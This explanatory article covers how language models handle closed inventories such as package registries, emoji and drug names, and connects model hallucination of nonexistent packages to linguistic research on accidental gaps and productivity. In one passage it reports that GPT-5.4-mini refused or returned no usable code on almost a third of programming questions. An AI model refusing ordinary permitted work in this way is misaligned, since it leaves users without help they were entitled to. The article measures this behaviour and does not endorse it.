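# How language models tell members of a closed inventory from plausible items that never existed

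## What is a closed inventory, and what counts as a plausible item that never existed?

Programmers who write in the language Rust can install a package called `serde_json`, which converts data to and from JSON, a common text format. They cannot install `serde_ultra`, because nobody has ever published a package of that name. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) invented the name in *Refusing the Impossible* to find out how language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, respond when a user asks for code that relies on it. Both names start with `serde`, the name of a popular Rust package, and add an underscore and a short word. A programmer new to Rust could not tell from the names which package exists and would have to check crates.io, the registry of published Rust packages.

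A closed inventory is a collection whose members at any given time are determined by an authoritative list rather than a rule. Examples include the packages on crates.io, the emoji in Unicode (the international standard for text on computers), the sections of a statute book and the official names of drugs. The even numbers are not a closed inventory, because anyone can tell that 4,718 is even without looking it up. A plausible non-member is an item that fits the inventory's naming pattern but has never been on the list, such as the package name `serde_ultra`. English also has plausible words that don't exist, which linguists call accidental gaps, though no authority keeps an official list of English words.

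Language models often treat plausible items that never existed as real. They write installation instructions for packages that nobody published, and many wrongly answer that Unicode contains a seahorse emoji.

### Four inventories compared

Closed inventories differ in size, how regular their names are and how the list changes. In the table below, the emoji count is Emojipedia's expected total after the 2026 additions, from *What's New On World Emoji Day 2026* (July 2026). The drug count comes from an undated passage of the World Health Organization's *Health products policy and standards*. The package counts for the main Python registry (PyPI) and the main JavaScript registry (npm) come from Churilov (2026), *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

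| Inventory | Size | Regularity of the names | How the list changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 3,972 | Low for single pictures, high for combinations such as flags | A committee approves additions for each release |
| Sections of a statute book | Tens of thousands in a large national code | Very high: running numbers, with letters for later insertions | A legislature enacts, amends and repeals |
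| International drug names | More than 8,000 | High at the end of the name, deliberately free at the start | Experts select names, which then pass through an objection period |
| Package registries | About 857,000 (PyPI) and 4.2 million (npm) | Loose conventions that authors may ignore | Anyone uploads, at any time |

Emoji show the difference between a pattern and a list most clearly, because the standard contains both. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026) gives software developers a short pattern that matches every "possible emoji" and some extras, and advises them to filter out the extras with further tests or by checking against the official set. For flags, the pattern accepts any two of 26 special letters, which makes 676 pairs, but many correspond to no country or region and so have no flag. The size of the inventory also depends on what one counts. The 2026 release added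 nine emoji characters but 19 displayable items, because two of the nine, a pair of sideways thumbs, also come in skin tones.

An international nonproprietary name, the generic name of a drug substance, typically joins a random "fantasy" prefix to a shared ending called a stem (*Strengthening Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance by Using International Nonproprietary Name (INN) Stems*). The stem marks the class of drug. Anyone can make a convincing non-member by putting a pronounceable syllable or two in front of a real stem. WHO staff check every suggested name for similarity to published names and trademarks, so few real names are very close to one another.

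Package registries have no such spacing. Churilov collected 104 package names that five models all invented, and 81 of them were within two single-character edits of a registered package. With millions of names taken, almost any short string is close to a real one, so closeness is of little use in telling whether a package exists. Statute numbers are even closer together. In a code that runs from section 1 to section 410, "section 412" looks as plausible as "section 409".

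### Which list, and on what date

"Closed" means closed at a given date. The Unicode editors give the example of the chess pawn, which was not an emoji in version 5.0 of the emoji data but was one in version 11.0. The lighthouse became an emoji on 16 September 2026, when the Unicode Consortium (2026) released version 18.0 of its standard. An apple core appeared in draft documents for version 17.0 but was not added, and the Consortium later removed it from the approved list for 18.0 as well. It is a plausible non-member, although anyone who read the drafts has seen it presented as a future emoji.

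According to WHO's *INN 82nd Executive Summary* (2026), experts selected 275 new drug names at a single consultation. WHO first publishes such names as proposed, allows four months for objections, and only then recommends them, so for a while a name is on the official list of proposed names but not on the list of recommended ones.

Package registries change constantly. The PyPI (2025) review of the year reported more than 130,000 new projects, or over 350 a day. Anyone with an email address can add one, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. A name that a model invents can therefore become a real package later. Of 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 acquired a package within about six months, so Churilov judged each name by whether it existed when the model produced it. Registries also remove packages. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had once hosted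 malware that the registries then removed. Those names are former members, like repealed sections of a statute, and a model that produces one is repeating outdated information rather than inventing a name, as it would be with `serde_ultra`.

Whether an item counts as a member also depends on which list is meant. WHO does not issue international names for substances with long-established names, so morphine is a real drug but is missing from WHO's list. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a model that was asked for Python packages to work with a weather centre's tools. It suggested two real ones, `cffi` and `iris`, and two that do not exist in Python, `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`. But `ecmwfr` is a real package for R, another programming language with its own registry, so the name belongs to a different inventory from the one requested.

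### Three judgements that are easy to confuse

The claim "This is not on the list" is about the list, so making it safely requires the whole list or an equivalent. Someone who says "I do not know this item" is describing their own knowledge, and the item may still exist. Most people could truthfully say this of most drug names. The claim "This could not be on the list" is about the naming rules, so a person can make it without having the list.

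Churilov's checking procedure first discards names that the registries would reject under their own rules, such as names containing a space. This removed 81 Python names and 150 JavaScript names. The procedure then queries each registry by two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. It counts a name as absent only if every query returns "not found". If the methods disagree or a server fails to give a clear reply, it counts the name as unknown, as happened with 21 Python names. Few people or models apply such thorough checks before treating an item they have not encountered as nonexistent. That inference is sound only if they would have encountered the item had it existed, which is a reasonable assumption for emoji but not for npm, with its 4.2 million names.

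Naming rules also change. *Nomenclature of therapies in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that by 2021 WHO had issued almost 900 names ending in *-mab*, the stem for antibody drugs, and that it replaced the stem with four new ones because so many names used it. An invented *-mab* name was a possible future member of the inventory in 2020, but under the present rules WHO would not issue it to a new drug.

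There is some evidence that models also handle these judgements separately. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 models programming requests that could not be fulfilled. Some requests violated a theorem or contradicted themselves, so they could never be satisfied. Others named a package or feature that could exist but didn't. Larger models did better on both kinds, but they improved more on the theoretical impossibilities, where the smallest models wrote baseless code 84% of the time and the largest 32%. On the plausible but nonexistent items, the rate fell from 88% to 61%.

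### How a language model produces a name

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a whole common word, or a fragment of a rare one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole name is the product of the steps:

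P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the name, and the bar means "given". After `serde` and an underscore, `json` has a high probability because many texts contain `serde_json`. `ultra` also has some probability because it is a common ending for product names, and a request for something very fast may raise that probability. Unless developers connect the model to a registry or a search tool, it generates the name without looking anything up.

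The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. The review *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing* stresses that this procedure rewards likely sequences rather than true ones. The text also stops at some date, so a model can be right about the registry as it stood then but wrong about it today. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant that responds to requests.

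Developers can also use post-training to encourage abstention, which means answering "I don't know" or "this item does not seem to exist." These answers correspond to two of the three judgements above, and most tests give credit for either. When a model should have abstained but didn't, the result is usually called hallucination. That term is broader than the subject here because it covers any fluent statement that is false or unsupported, including a wrong dose for a real drug.

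### Two errors and three tests

A model can make two kinds of error about a closed inventory. False acceptance is treating a non-member as a member, and false rejection is treating a member as a non-member or declining to answer about it. Both rates need to be measured, because a model that rejected every name would never commit a false acceptance but would be useless. Dasu and colleagues therefore paired their impossible requests with 91 solvable ones, for instance by replacing an invented Rust package with a real one that does the same job. Models wrongly refused in only 1 of 1,547 responses.

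One of the three ways researchers look for these errors is a planted-name test, in which the prompt mentions a non-member and the model should reject it. The `serde_ultra` request is an example. In microbiology, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and told them that they could answer "NA" for a species they did not know. The worst model accepted 92% of the names and the best 0.5%. A planted name tests more than knowledge, because the user has implied that the thing exists and the model may go along with it. *When helpfulness backfires* found that models complied with illogical requests about drugs even when they had the knowledge to spot the flaw.

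A spontaneous invention is a non-member that the model produces without being given it. Researchers measure spontaneous invention by asking ordinary questions and checking the names in the answers. Churilov asked each of five models about 40,000 programming questions and looked up the packages they used. Models also invent names outside software. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which gave models a Chinese pharmacists' licensing examination, reports that several made up drug names when a question was obscure.

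The remaining method is to ask for the whole inventory, or a well-defined part of it such as every emoji of a sea animal, and compare the answer with the list. This reveals both kinds of mistake, intruders and omissions. An omission does not prove that the model would reject the item, since it may accept the same item when asked about it directly. The method works only for small inventories, because a list like the package names on npm is too long for a single answer.

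The rates from these tests are not comparable because they have different denominators. A planted-name test estimates the share of non-members that the model accepts, while a count of spontaneous inventions estimates the share of items the model writes that are non-members. In the second case the model selects the items, and it mostly selects famous packages. A request for the full list makes it write obscure ones too, where it is more likely to go wrong.

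DeepSeek-V3.2 appears in both software studies, with very different results. It accepted the invented package in all 22 of the requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages that Dasu and colleagues gave it. In Churilov's study, it invented 2.93% of the JavaScript packages it mentioned. DeepSeek may have switched the model behind its service around the time of Churilov's run, but that would hardly explain so large a difference. Both figures can be right, because a model may accept any package a user names and still mostly choose well-known packages when the user doesn't name one.

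Two ways of counting spontaneous inventions can disagree about which model is worse. Of Churilov's five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by package mentions (5.02%) but the lowest by answers containing at least one invented package (2.15%), largely because it refused or returned no usable code on almost a third of the questions. A rate that pools all packages gives more weight to answers that name many packages, and in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), models ranged from about one package per question to about twelve. The rates also depend on the reference list and on what counts as an invention. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth when Churilov replaced old package lists with live registry checks and stopped counting correct import statements as inventions.

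## What does linguistics say about words that could exist but do not?

English has the word "brick" but no word "blick", although many English words begin with *bl-* and many end in *-ick*. Linguists call this an accidental gap, because no rule about English sounds excludes the word. "Bnick" is a systematic gap, because English words do not begin with *bn-*. The examples go back to Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle, who discussed them in *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968). Package registries have both kinds of gap. The name `serde_ultra` is an accidental gap, while a name containing a space is a systematic one, because the registries' rules forbid spaces.

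### How sharp is the line between the two kinds of gap?

Chomsky and Halle thought that dividing forms into existing words, accidental gaps and impossible words was too coarse. Mayer (2025) recounts in *Reconciling categorical and gradient models of phonotactics* that they added a third invented form, "bnzk", and observed that "bnick" is a worse candidate for an English word than "blick" but a better one than "bnzk". They wanted a theory to assign every form a "degree of admissibility". They proposed measuring this by the smallest number of changes to the features of a form's sounds that would turn the form into an existing word. Albright (2009), in *Feature-based generalisation as a source of gradient acceptability*, ranks more forms, placing "bwick" between "blick" and "bnick", and "bzick" below all three.

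Linguists agree that people's ratings of invented words are graded but disagree about why. Some hold that the rules for combining sounds are a matter of degree. Others hold that the rules give only a yes or no and that the gradation comes from elsewhere, such as mishearing. Mayer cites an experiment in which Korean speakers' ratings varied partly because they misperceived certain groups of consonants. Linguists also dispute whether people judge an invented word by its likeness to words they know or by how common its sequences of sounds are. Albright (2007), in *Gradient phonological acceptability as a grammatical effect*, describes a study in which Bailey and Hahn concluded that both matter.

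Mayer tested the yes-or-no view against the graded one in Turkish, where the vowels in a word tend to match. The plural ending, for example, is *-ler* after *kedi* (cat) but *-lar* after *kuş* (bird). Mayer used a program to generate every possible five-sound word of a simple shape, removed the real words and sampled 576 of the rest. Eighty-five native speakers then used a slider to rate how suitable these sounded as Turkish words. Mayer compared the average ratings with scores from five methods based only on the vowels. The best method multiplied the probabilities of each vowel given the one before it, and its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings. Three yes-or-no methods reached between 0.36 and 0.46, and a method that counted broken rules reached 0.38. The strongest yes-or-no method came out slightly ahead on one of three correlation measures, but it had an advantage because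 Mayer chose its cut-off to fit these same ratings. The result favours graded rules, but Mayer tested only one pattern in one language.

Whether a missing word is an accidental gap, which the rules allow, or a systematic one, which they exclude, also depends on which rules one assumes. Belz (2000), in *Multi-Syllable Phonotactic Modelling*, counted 14,333 different syllables in a database of English words and found that 56% occurred in only one position: at the start of a word, in the middle, at the end, or as a whole word. A grammar that ignores position allows all of these syllables everywhere, so it classes as accidental many gaps that a stricter grammar classes as systematic.

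These scores measure how well a word fits the patterns of a language, not whether it exists, which is what matters for a closed inventory. "Brick" and "blick" fit the patterns of English about equally well. "Sphinx" is a word, but it fits them worse than "blick" does, because English words hardly ever begin with an *sf* sound. No cut-off on a scale of fit could therefore separate all the real words from all the invented ones. People know that "blick" is not a word because they remember individual words. Mayer's best method multiplies step-by-step probabilities, as a language model does, but it uses only neighbouring vowels. A language model's probabilities depend on the whole name so far, so the model can also store particular names, and its probabilities mix fit and memory.

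### Gaps among words built from parts

Other gaps appear where speakers build words from meaningful parts. English has "ruthless", "unkempt" and "gormless", but "ruthful" and "kempt" are rare and "gormful" does not seem to occur. These unpaired words have different histories. "Combed" replaced "kempt" in ordinary use, while "unkempt" survived. "Dishevelled" came from Old French *deschevelé*, so English never had a "shevelled" for it to negate. Speakers sometimes fill such a gap for fun, as with "gruntle" around 1938. Because English has no official list of words, it is often hard to tell whether a word is missing or just uncommon.

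Some gaps have a more definite cause. English makes nouns from adjectives with *-ness*, so "youngness" would be regular, but speakers say "youth". Mark Aronoff, a linguist who wrote an influential book on word formation in 1976, described this as blocking, in which an existing word keeps a regular word with the same meaning out of use. "Thief" also blocks "stealer". Goldberg (2018), in *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity*, explains blocking by what speakers need. They use the conventional expression if there is one and coin a new word if there isn't, as with "pre-Trump" for a political period that had no other name.

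A paradigm is the set of grammatical forms of one word. It has a paradigm gap when speakers avoid a form that the rule would supply, even though no other form of the word takes its place. Most English dialects have "isn't" and "aren't" but no "amn't". About a hundred Russian verbs lack the form that goes with "I" in the present or future. One of them means "to talk rudely", so Russian speakers can use it about someone else but must find another way to say it about themselves. Speakers learn to avoid these regular forms without being given a list of them. A language model would likewise have to learn to avoid `serde_ultra`, even though the name follows a regular pattern.

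### Measuring productivity

Whether speakers would accept a newly coined form depends on the productivity of its pattern, which is how readily the pattern yields new accepted forms. The suffix *-ness* is productive, and Goldberg's examples include "crumbliness" and "dingbattiness". Speakers would not accept "coldth" for "cold", because the *-th* in "warmth" and "strength" is no longer used to make new words.

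The obvious measure is how many words already have the ending, but that records past success. Baayen, in *Corpus linguistics in morphology*, compares a pattern with a company that has a large share of its market but hardly any buyers left to win. To estimate the room for growth, Baayen uses words that occur exactly once in a large collection of text, or corpus:

P = (different words with the affix that occur once) / (all occurrences of words with the affix)

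The ratio estimates the probability that the next word with a given affix (a prefix or suffix) will be new to the corpus. If speakers keep coining words with the affix, many of those words will occur only once in the corpus. If speakers only reuse a fixed stock, the same words recur, so the denominator grows and P approaches zero, as happens with *-th*, which appears in a few common words.

Baayen works the measure out for two Dutch affixes in a corpus of 42 million words. The prefix *ver-*, which forms verbs, looks more successful on a simple count, with 985 different words against 370 for *-ster*, a suffix for women who do something. It also has more words that occur once, 274 against 161. But Dutch speakers find it easy to think of new words in *-ster* and very hard to think of new ones in *ver-*. P agrees with them:

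| Affix | Different words | Words that occur once | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| *-ster* | 370 | 161 | 0.031 |
| *ver-* | 985 | 274 | 0.001 |

About one in 32 occurrences of *-ster* words would be a new word, compared with one in 1,000 for *ver-*. The difference comes from the denominator of P, which is the number of times words with the affix occur. A P of 0.031 implies that *-ster* words occurred only about 5,200 times in the whole corpus, while *ver-* words must have occurred hundreds of thousands of times. In an experiment, people who had five minutes to list words with a given affix also invented many more with *-ster* than with *ver-*. For English, *Productivity and English derivation* reports that measures of this kind agree well with linguists' intuitions.

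How often a pattern is used is a poor guide to its productivity, meaning how readily it forms new words. Of 1,600 simple English verbs that Baayen discusses, only 146 are irregular, but these occur about 1.8 million times in a corpus, while all the regular ones occur about 730,000 times. One explanation is that people store very common words whole. In *Parsing and Productivity*, Hay and Baayen (2001) examined 80 English affixes and compared each word's frequency with that of its base. They found that 17.3% of the words in *-ment*, such as "government", are more common than their base, but only 0.6% of those in *-ness* are. They argue that listeners recognise such words whole, without noticing the suffix, and that a word supports a pattern only if people break it into parts.

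P has drawbacks. It falls as a corpus grows, so values from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. Säily found it unusable for comparing social groups within a large corpus of British English (*Variation in morphological productivity in the BNC*). Words that occur once can also be centuries old, and a careless computer search picks up words that only look as if they contain the affix.

Baayen, Berg and Mohamed (2025), in *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity*, propose a different test of a pattern's productivity, which is to train a computational model on some of the pattern's words and count how many unfamiliar ones it interprets correctly. With Finnish nouns, which fall into 49 classes by their endings, the model did better on classes with more members and more words that occur only once, in line with the older measures. They expect much weaker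 generalisation from compounds such as "doghouse", even though compounding is one of the most productive patterns in English. Almost any two nouns can combine and the relation between them varies, so the parts are a poor guide to what the whole means.

### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

P is a matter of degree. Yang (2016), in *The price of linguistic productivity*, proposed a threshold instead. According to the Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to N items is productive only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

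e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 items the limit is 100 / 4.605, or about 21.7. A learner who finds more exceptions than that memorises the individual forms and does not extend the rule.

Yang's *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* derives the formula from an argument about speed. Suppose that a speaker looks up words one by one in a list, most common first, and that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Finding a word in a list of 100 then takes about 19.3 steps on average. With a rule, the speaker searches only the exceptions and applies the rule if the word is not among them. If there are 10 exceptions, the average falls to about 9.3 steps, so the rule is faster. With 40 exceptions, it rises to about 27.7, because the speaker must check all 40 before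 applying the rule to any regular word, and a plain list is faster. For a list of N words, the two methods take equally long when there are about N / ln N exceptions.

The English past tense passes the test. In a corpus of speech to children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular, below the limit of about 147 exceptions. As a set grows, the limit becomes a smaller share of it, falling from 40% of 10 items to 21% of 100 and 14% of 1,000, so a pattern can look productive to a beginner but not later. For example, children say "I said them no" on the model of "I gave them a book". Of the 40 most common English verbs with a suitable meaning, 10 do not allow this construction, which is within the limit, but of the top 50, 16 do not, which is over it. On Yang's account, children overextend the pattern while they know mainly common verbs and stop once they have learned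 rarer ones.

The principle could also explain paradigm gaps. If a rule has to pass a threshold before learners adopt it, sometimes no rule will pass, and speakers will have only the forms they have heard. If learners instead adopted the most common pattern, they would always have one to apply, and there would be no gaps. In *How to wake up irregular (and speechless)*, Yang argues that counts of this kind predict the absence of "amn't".

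An exception in this sense is a word that the learner has heard used in a way that breaks the rule. Often, though, the learner just hasn't heard the regular form yet. Yang added the Sufficiency Principle for this situation. Under it, the learner extends a rule to all N candidate items only after hearing at least N − N / ln N of them follow it. With 100 candidates, that means at least 79 (100 − 21.7 = 78.3, rounded up).

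Goldberg considers this far too demanding. If a speaker knows 1,000 nouns and names that could take *pre-*, the principle requires the speaker to have heard about 855 of them with it, even if there are no exceptions. Nobody has heard 855 words with *pre-*, yet people easily coin new ones. Learners would also have to remember every regular case to keep count, although a rule is supposed to save them from that. Yang replied that words like "truck" and "milk" do not count towards N for *pre-*, because people can learn a noun without considering every way of using it. That answers the example but leaves N loosely defined. If N covers only the nouns that a learner has heard with *pre-*, all of them follow the rule and the test is trivial.

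Another criticism, from the linguist Hans-Olav Enger, is that minority patterns can be productive too. Only 13 of about 450 common German nouns form their plural with *-s*, but German speakers readily use it for new words such as "iPhone". Yang replied in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* (2023) that learners who find no general rule divide the words into groups, for instance by gender or final sound, and test again within each group. Once other rules cover most nouns, *-s* can apply to the rest. This works, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a researcher might keep dividing the words until a rule passes. Yang accepts that researchers need independent evidence that children know the relevant distinctions by the age in question.

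The experimental support is striking, though on a small scale. In a study that Yang describes, children learned nine invented nouns, for which the limit is about 4.1 exceptions. When five nouns shared a plural ending and four were exceptions, nearly all the children extended the ending to new nouns. When three shared it and six were exceptions, none did. In another study, 14-month-olds generalised a word-order pattern that had five exceptions among 16 examples, but not one that had six. The limit for 16 is 5.8. Adults instead tend to reproduce the proportions they have heard.

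Yang concedes that the formula works better than it should, given its derivation. The approximation behind it is poor for small sets, and an exact calculation for nine nouns would allow three exceptions, but the children tolerated four. The infants also heard all the examples equally often, contrary to Zipf's law. The threshold may therefore describe what children do without explaining why they do it. Kapatsinski doubts both that the brain searches word lists one item at a time and that productivity is all or nothing.

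### From words to inventories

Most of these notions have a counterpart in closed inventories:

| Notion | Among words | In a closed inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental gap | "blick" | `serde_ultra` |
| Systematic gap | "bnick" | A package name with a space |
| Blocking | "youth" keeps out "youngness" | Morphine has a long-established name, so WHO issues no other |
| Empty cell in a regular grid | "amn't" | A pair of flag letters with no country or region |
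| Productive pattern | *-ness* | A new prefix on a current drug stem |
| Pattern closed to new members | *-th* | *-mab*, which WHO no longer gives to new drugs |

Drug stems are productive in the linguist's sense, because WHO keeps approving new names that end in them. The stem *-mab* appears in many existing names but has been retired for new ones, which shows why Baayen separates a pattern's past success from its room for growth. Package names resemble compounds. Package authors can put almost any word after `serde_`, so a plausible combination is weak evidence that the package exists. Lists of drugs, packages, flags and statutes all contain only some of the names their patterns allow; statute numbering, for example, could continue past the last section.

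The following example illustrates how the Tolerance Principle would apply to such a list, but it is not a result from the literature. The list has 20 familiar sea animals: whale, orca, dolphin, seal, shark, pufferfish, octopus, squid, jellyfish, crab, lobster, shrimp, oyster, coral, seahorse, starfish, stingray, sea urchin, eel and walrus. The principle allows the rule "sea animals have emoji" at most 20 / ln 20, or about 6.7, exceptions. Ma's *Testing the Tolerance Principle* gives the same limit for 20 verbs. In Unicode, the first 14 animals have an emoji (the pufferfish appears as "blowfish") and the last six do not, so the rule is just within the limit.

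The outcome depends on what the learner knows about the six gaps. A learner who knows that there is no walrus emoji can store the walrus as an exception, but one who has merely never seen a walrus emoji would extend the rule to it, which is a false acceptance. The outcome also depends on the choice of animals, which is the difficulty with N again. If a clam replaces the coral, there are seven gaps and the rule fails. The example does not show that language models generalise in this way. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) examines that question for small models.

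The analogy between words and inventory items fails because a new word becomes real through use. People began to say "googled", others understood them, and it became an English verb without anyone's approval. A walrus emoji would need a decision by the Unicode Consortium, and a new section of a statute needs an act of the legislature, however many people cite its number beforehand. Package registries are closer to language because no committee has to approve a new name, but someone still has to upload a package. So a speaker who coins "crumbliness" adds a usable word to the conversation, while a model's instruction to install `serde_ultra` falsely implies that the package is in the registry.

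The human error closest to a model accepting a nonexistent package name like `serde_ultra` is probably a child saying "goed" for "went". Yang cites a study of 20,000 past-tense forms in which children applied the regular ending to irregular verbs 8–10% of the time, but wrongly used an irregular pattern only 0.2% of the time. A child who says "goed" has learned the rule but does not yet reliably remember the exception. Similarly, a model that accepts `serde_ultra` has learned a real naming pattern without a firm record of which names exist. The child, however, keeps hearing "went" wherever "goed" would fit. No correct name regularly appears in place of `serde_ultra`, so a model has to infer from the name's absence alone that no such package exists.

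## Do language models know which words and idioms exist?

A language model has much more evidence about English words than about the packages on crates.io. If models can learn from absence alone that an item does not exist, they should do so first with words. English has no official list of words, so researchers use a dictionary or a very large collection of text as the reference.

### Coining new words

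Language models readily extend word-building patterns, and even early ones did so. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a small model on seven million characters of Wikipedia. About one in 20 of the words it generated appeared in neither its training text nor a dictionary. Some were nonsense, but "breaked" and "indicatement" each join a real verb to a suffix that attaches to verbs. The model had learned these patterns, but not that the existing words "broke" and "indication" block the new forms.

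In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) examined words generated by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that were not in its training data. They judged 96% of these words well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in comparable human text. GPT-2 used the correct ending, *-s* or *-es*, in 72 of 74 new plurals, but it also produced errors such as "752th" instead of "752nd".

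They also searched the training text for forms like "becomed" and "teached", and found an incorrect regular form for each of the 92 basic irregular English verbs. Some research on children assumes that a learner never hears such forms, so a child who says one must be applying a rule. That inference fails for a model trained on web pages. These forms also make it harder for a model to learn which words exist, because a form can occur in the text without being an accepted word.

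GPT-2 put 1.9% of its new words in quotation marks, compared with 0.15% of all its words, and human writers showed nearly the same contrast. The model apparently had some internal signal that a word was new, but it still coined such words.

### Rules or remembered examples?

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether GPT-J builds words by rule or by comparison with known words. A model that relies on comparison has to store a great many words, which it could at least use to tell real words from plausible invented ones, whereas a model that follows rules doesn't need to store each word. The researchers chose GPT-J, an open model, because its training text, the Pile, is public.

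Hofmann and colleagues tested how GPT-J chooses between *-ity* and *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* ("availability") and those in *-ish* take *-ness* ("selfishness"), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. For each of these four endings, they generated 50 adjectives that never occur in the Pile, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Using 12 prompts, they checked which of the two possible nouns GPT-J assigned the higher probability.

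For comparison, they trained two much simpler models on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile. A rule-based model learns general rules, such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*", and applies the most reliable one that fits. An exemplar-based model stores all the examples and picks the ending whose examples have the highest total similarity to the new adjective. "Analogical" here means relying on such similarities, as in forming "friquishness" from "friquish" because "selfish" has "selfishness". Each model came in two versions, one counting each distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence. The table gives the share of GPT-J's choices that each version matched.

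| Adjective ending | Rules, counting words | Rules, counting occurrences | Examples, counting words | Examples, counting occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All four versions make the same predictions for the regular endings, so those endings cannot separate the explanations. On the variable endings, the exemplar model that counts occurrences does best. Its lead is clear for *-ous*, but for *-ive* its lead over the matching rule model is not statistically significant. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule for *-tive* gives "pepulativity", but GPT-J and this exemplar model both favoured "pepulativeness". The exemplar model gives weight to close neighbours like "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times in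 the Pile, compared with only 26 times for "manipulativity".

Another test used real adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns. GPT-J preferred that noun more strongly when it occurred over 100 times than when it occurred ten times or fewer. This held for every ending and every prompt, even for *-ish* and *-less*, where a rule would rarely fail. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the endings, since a rule would treat common and rare words alike.

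That conclusion is a little too strong, because a system that had a rule and also remembered common words would show the same effect. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 uses both methods, because it sometimes added a suffix to a stem that had appeared only in the prompt or in its own earlier output, as when it wrote "LHAWs" after "LHAW". It is unlikely to have learned which words such a stem resembled. The evidence that models store words is stronger. Across 48,995 adjectives from the Pile, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in its training text 89.5% of the time.

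People seem to generalise differently. When 22 English speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, the exemplar model that counts each word once matched their choices best. GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63.2% of the *-ive* adjectives and 50.3% of the *-ous* ones, where guessing would give 50%. The more capable GPT-4 did worse, at 44% and 40%. People also find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts. GPT-J showed no such effect, and its probabilities followed word frequency much more closely than people's ratings did. In principle, this should make a model less likely to mistake an unknown word for a known one just because the word has familiar parts.

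### Patterns without a stopping point

Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, a learner gives up a rule entirely once the exceptions pass a threshold. Friedman and colleagues looked for that threshold in BabyBERTa, a small model designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears. Each training sentence consisted of three invented words followed by the same words in a different order. One reordering was the rule and another was the exception. The researchers varied the number of sentences and the share of exceptions, then tested whether the model preferred the rule's order for words it had not seen.

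Accuracy fell gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at the threshold. The same happened with a simpler rule, that a string of zeros and ones should start with a one. Repetition also affected accuracy, although under the principle only the number of different examples should matter. Infants had learned a similar rule from 16 sentences, but the model, given 4,000, learned nothing from four passes through the data and a good deal from ten.

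Paradigm gaps, where a word lacks an expected form, are a more direct test of whether a model learns where a pattern stops. In *Falling Through the Gaps*, Beser (2021) trained two kinds of neural network to produce the "I" form of Russian verbs, then tested them on 63 verbs that lack one. Both networks produced the missing forms anyway. Average confidence was 0.95 for verbs that have the form and 0.86 for those that lack it in the older kind of network, and 0.46 and 0.39 in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Beser considered neither difference significant.

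The test was hard because the networks had to give an answer and were trained only on verbs that have the form. It shows what pattern learning does by default. A large language model might do better because it has been trained on a great deal of Russian text in which those forms hardly appear.

### Telling words from pseudowords

Psychologists call invented words like "blick" pseudowords and use them in lexical decision tasks, in which people say whether a string of letters is a word. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, adapted the task for language models by pairing real words with similar pseudowords, such as "sending" with "monding". A model got a pair right if it gave the real word the higher probability.

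Without any context, the best model that reads text in tokens correctly picked common words over invented ones 87.8% of the time, while small models that read one letter at a time scored 97% to 99%. The difference almost vanished when the words appeared in sentences where the real word fit, with the larger token-based models scoring about 98%. In randomly chosen sentences, where the real word made no sense, those models scored about 77%. Much of these models' apparent knowledge of words is therefore knowledge of what fits the sentence.

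Tokens may be part of the problem, because they often split a word at places that have nothing to do with its meaning. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), Chen, Loca and colleagues report that GPT-4o splits the Italian pseudoword "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". They found that five models mostly did no better than chance at matching Italians' intuitions about which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real word. Still, some information about whole words survives the splitting. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a simple classifier could tell real words from reshuffled tokens using the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 7B. However, reshuffled tokens are easier to tell from real words than carefully made pseudowords are.

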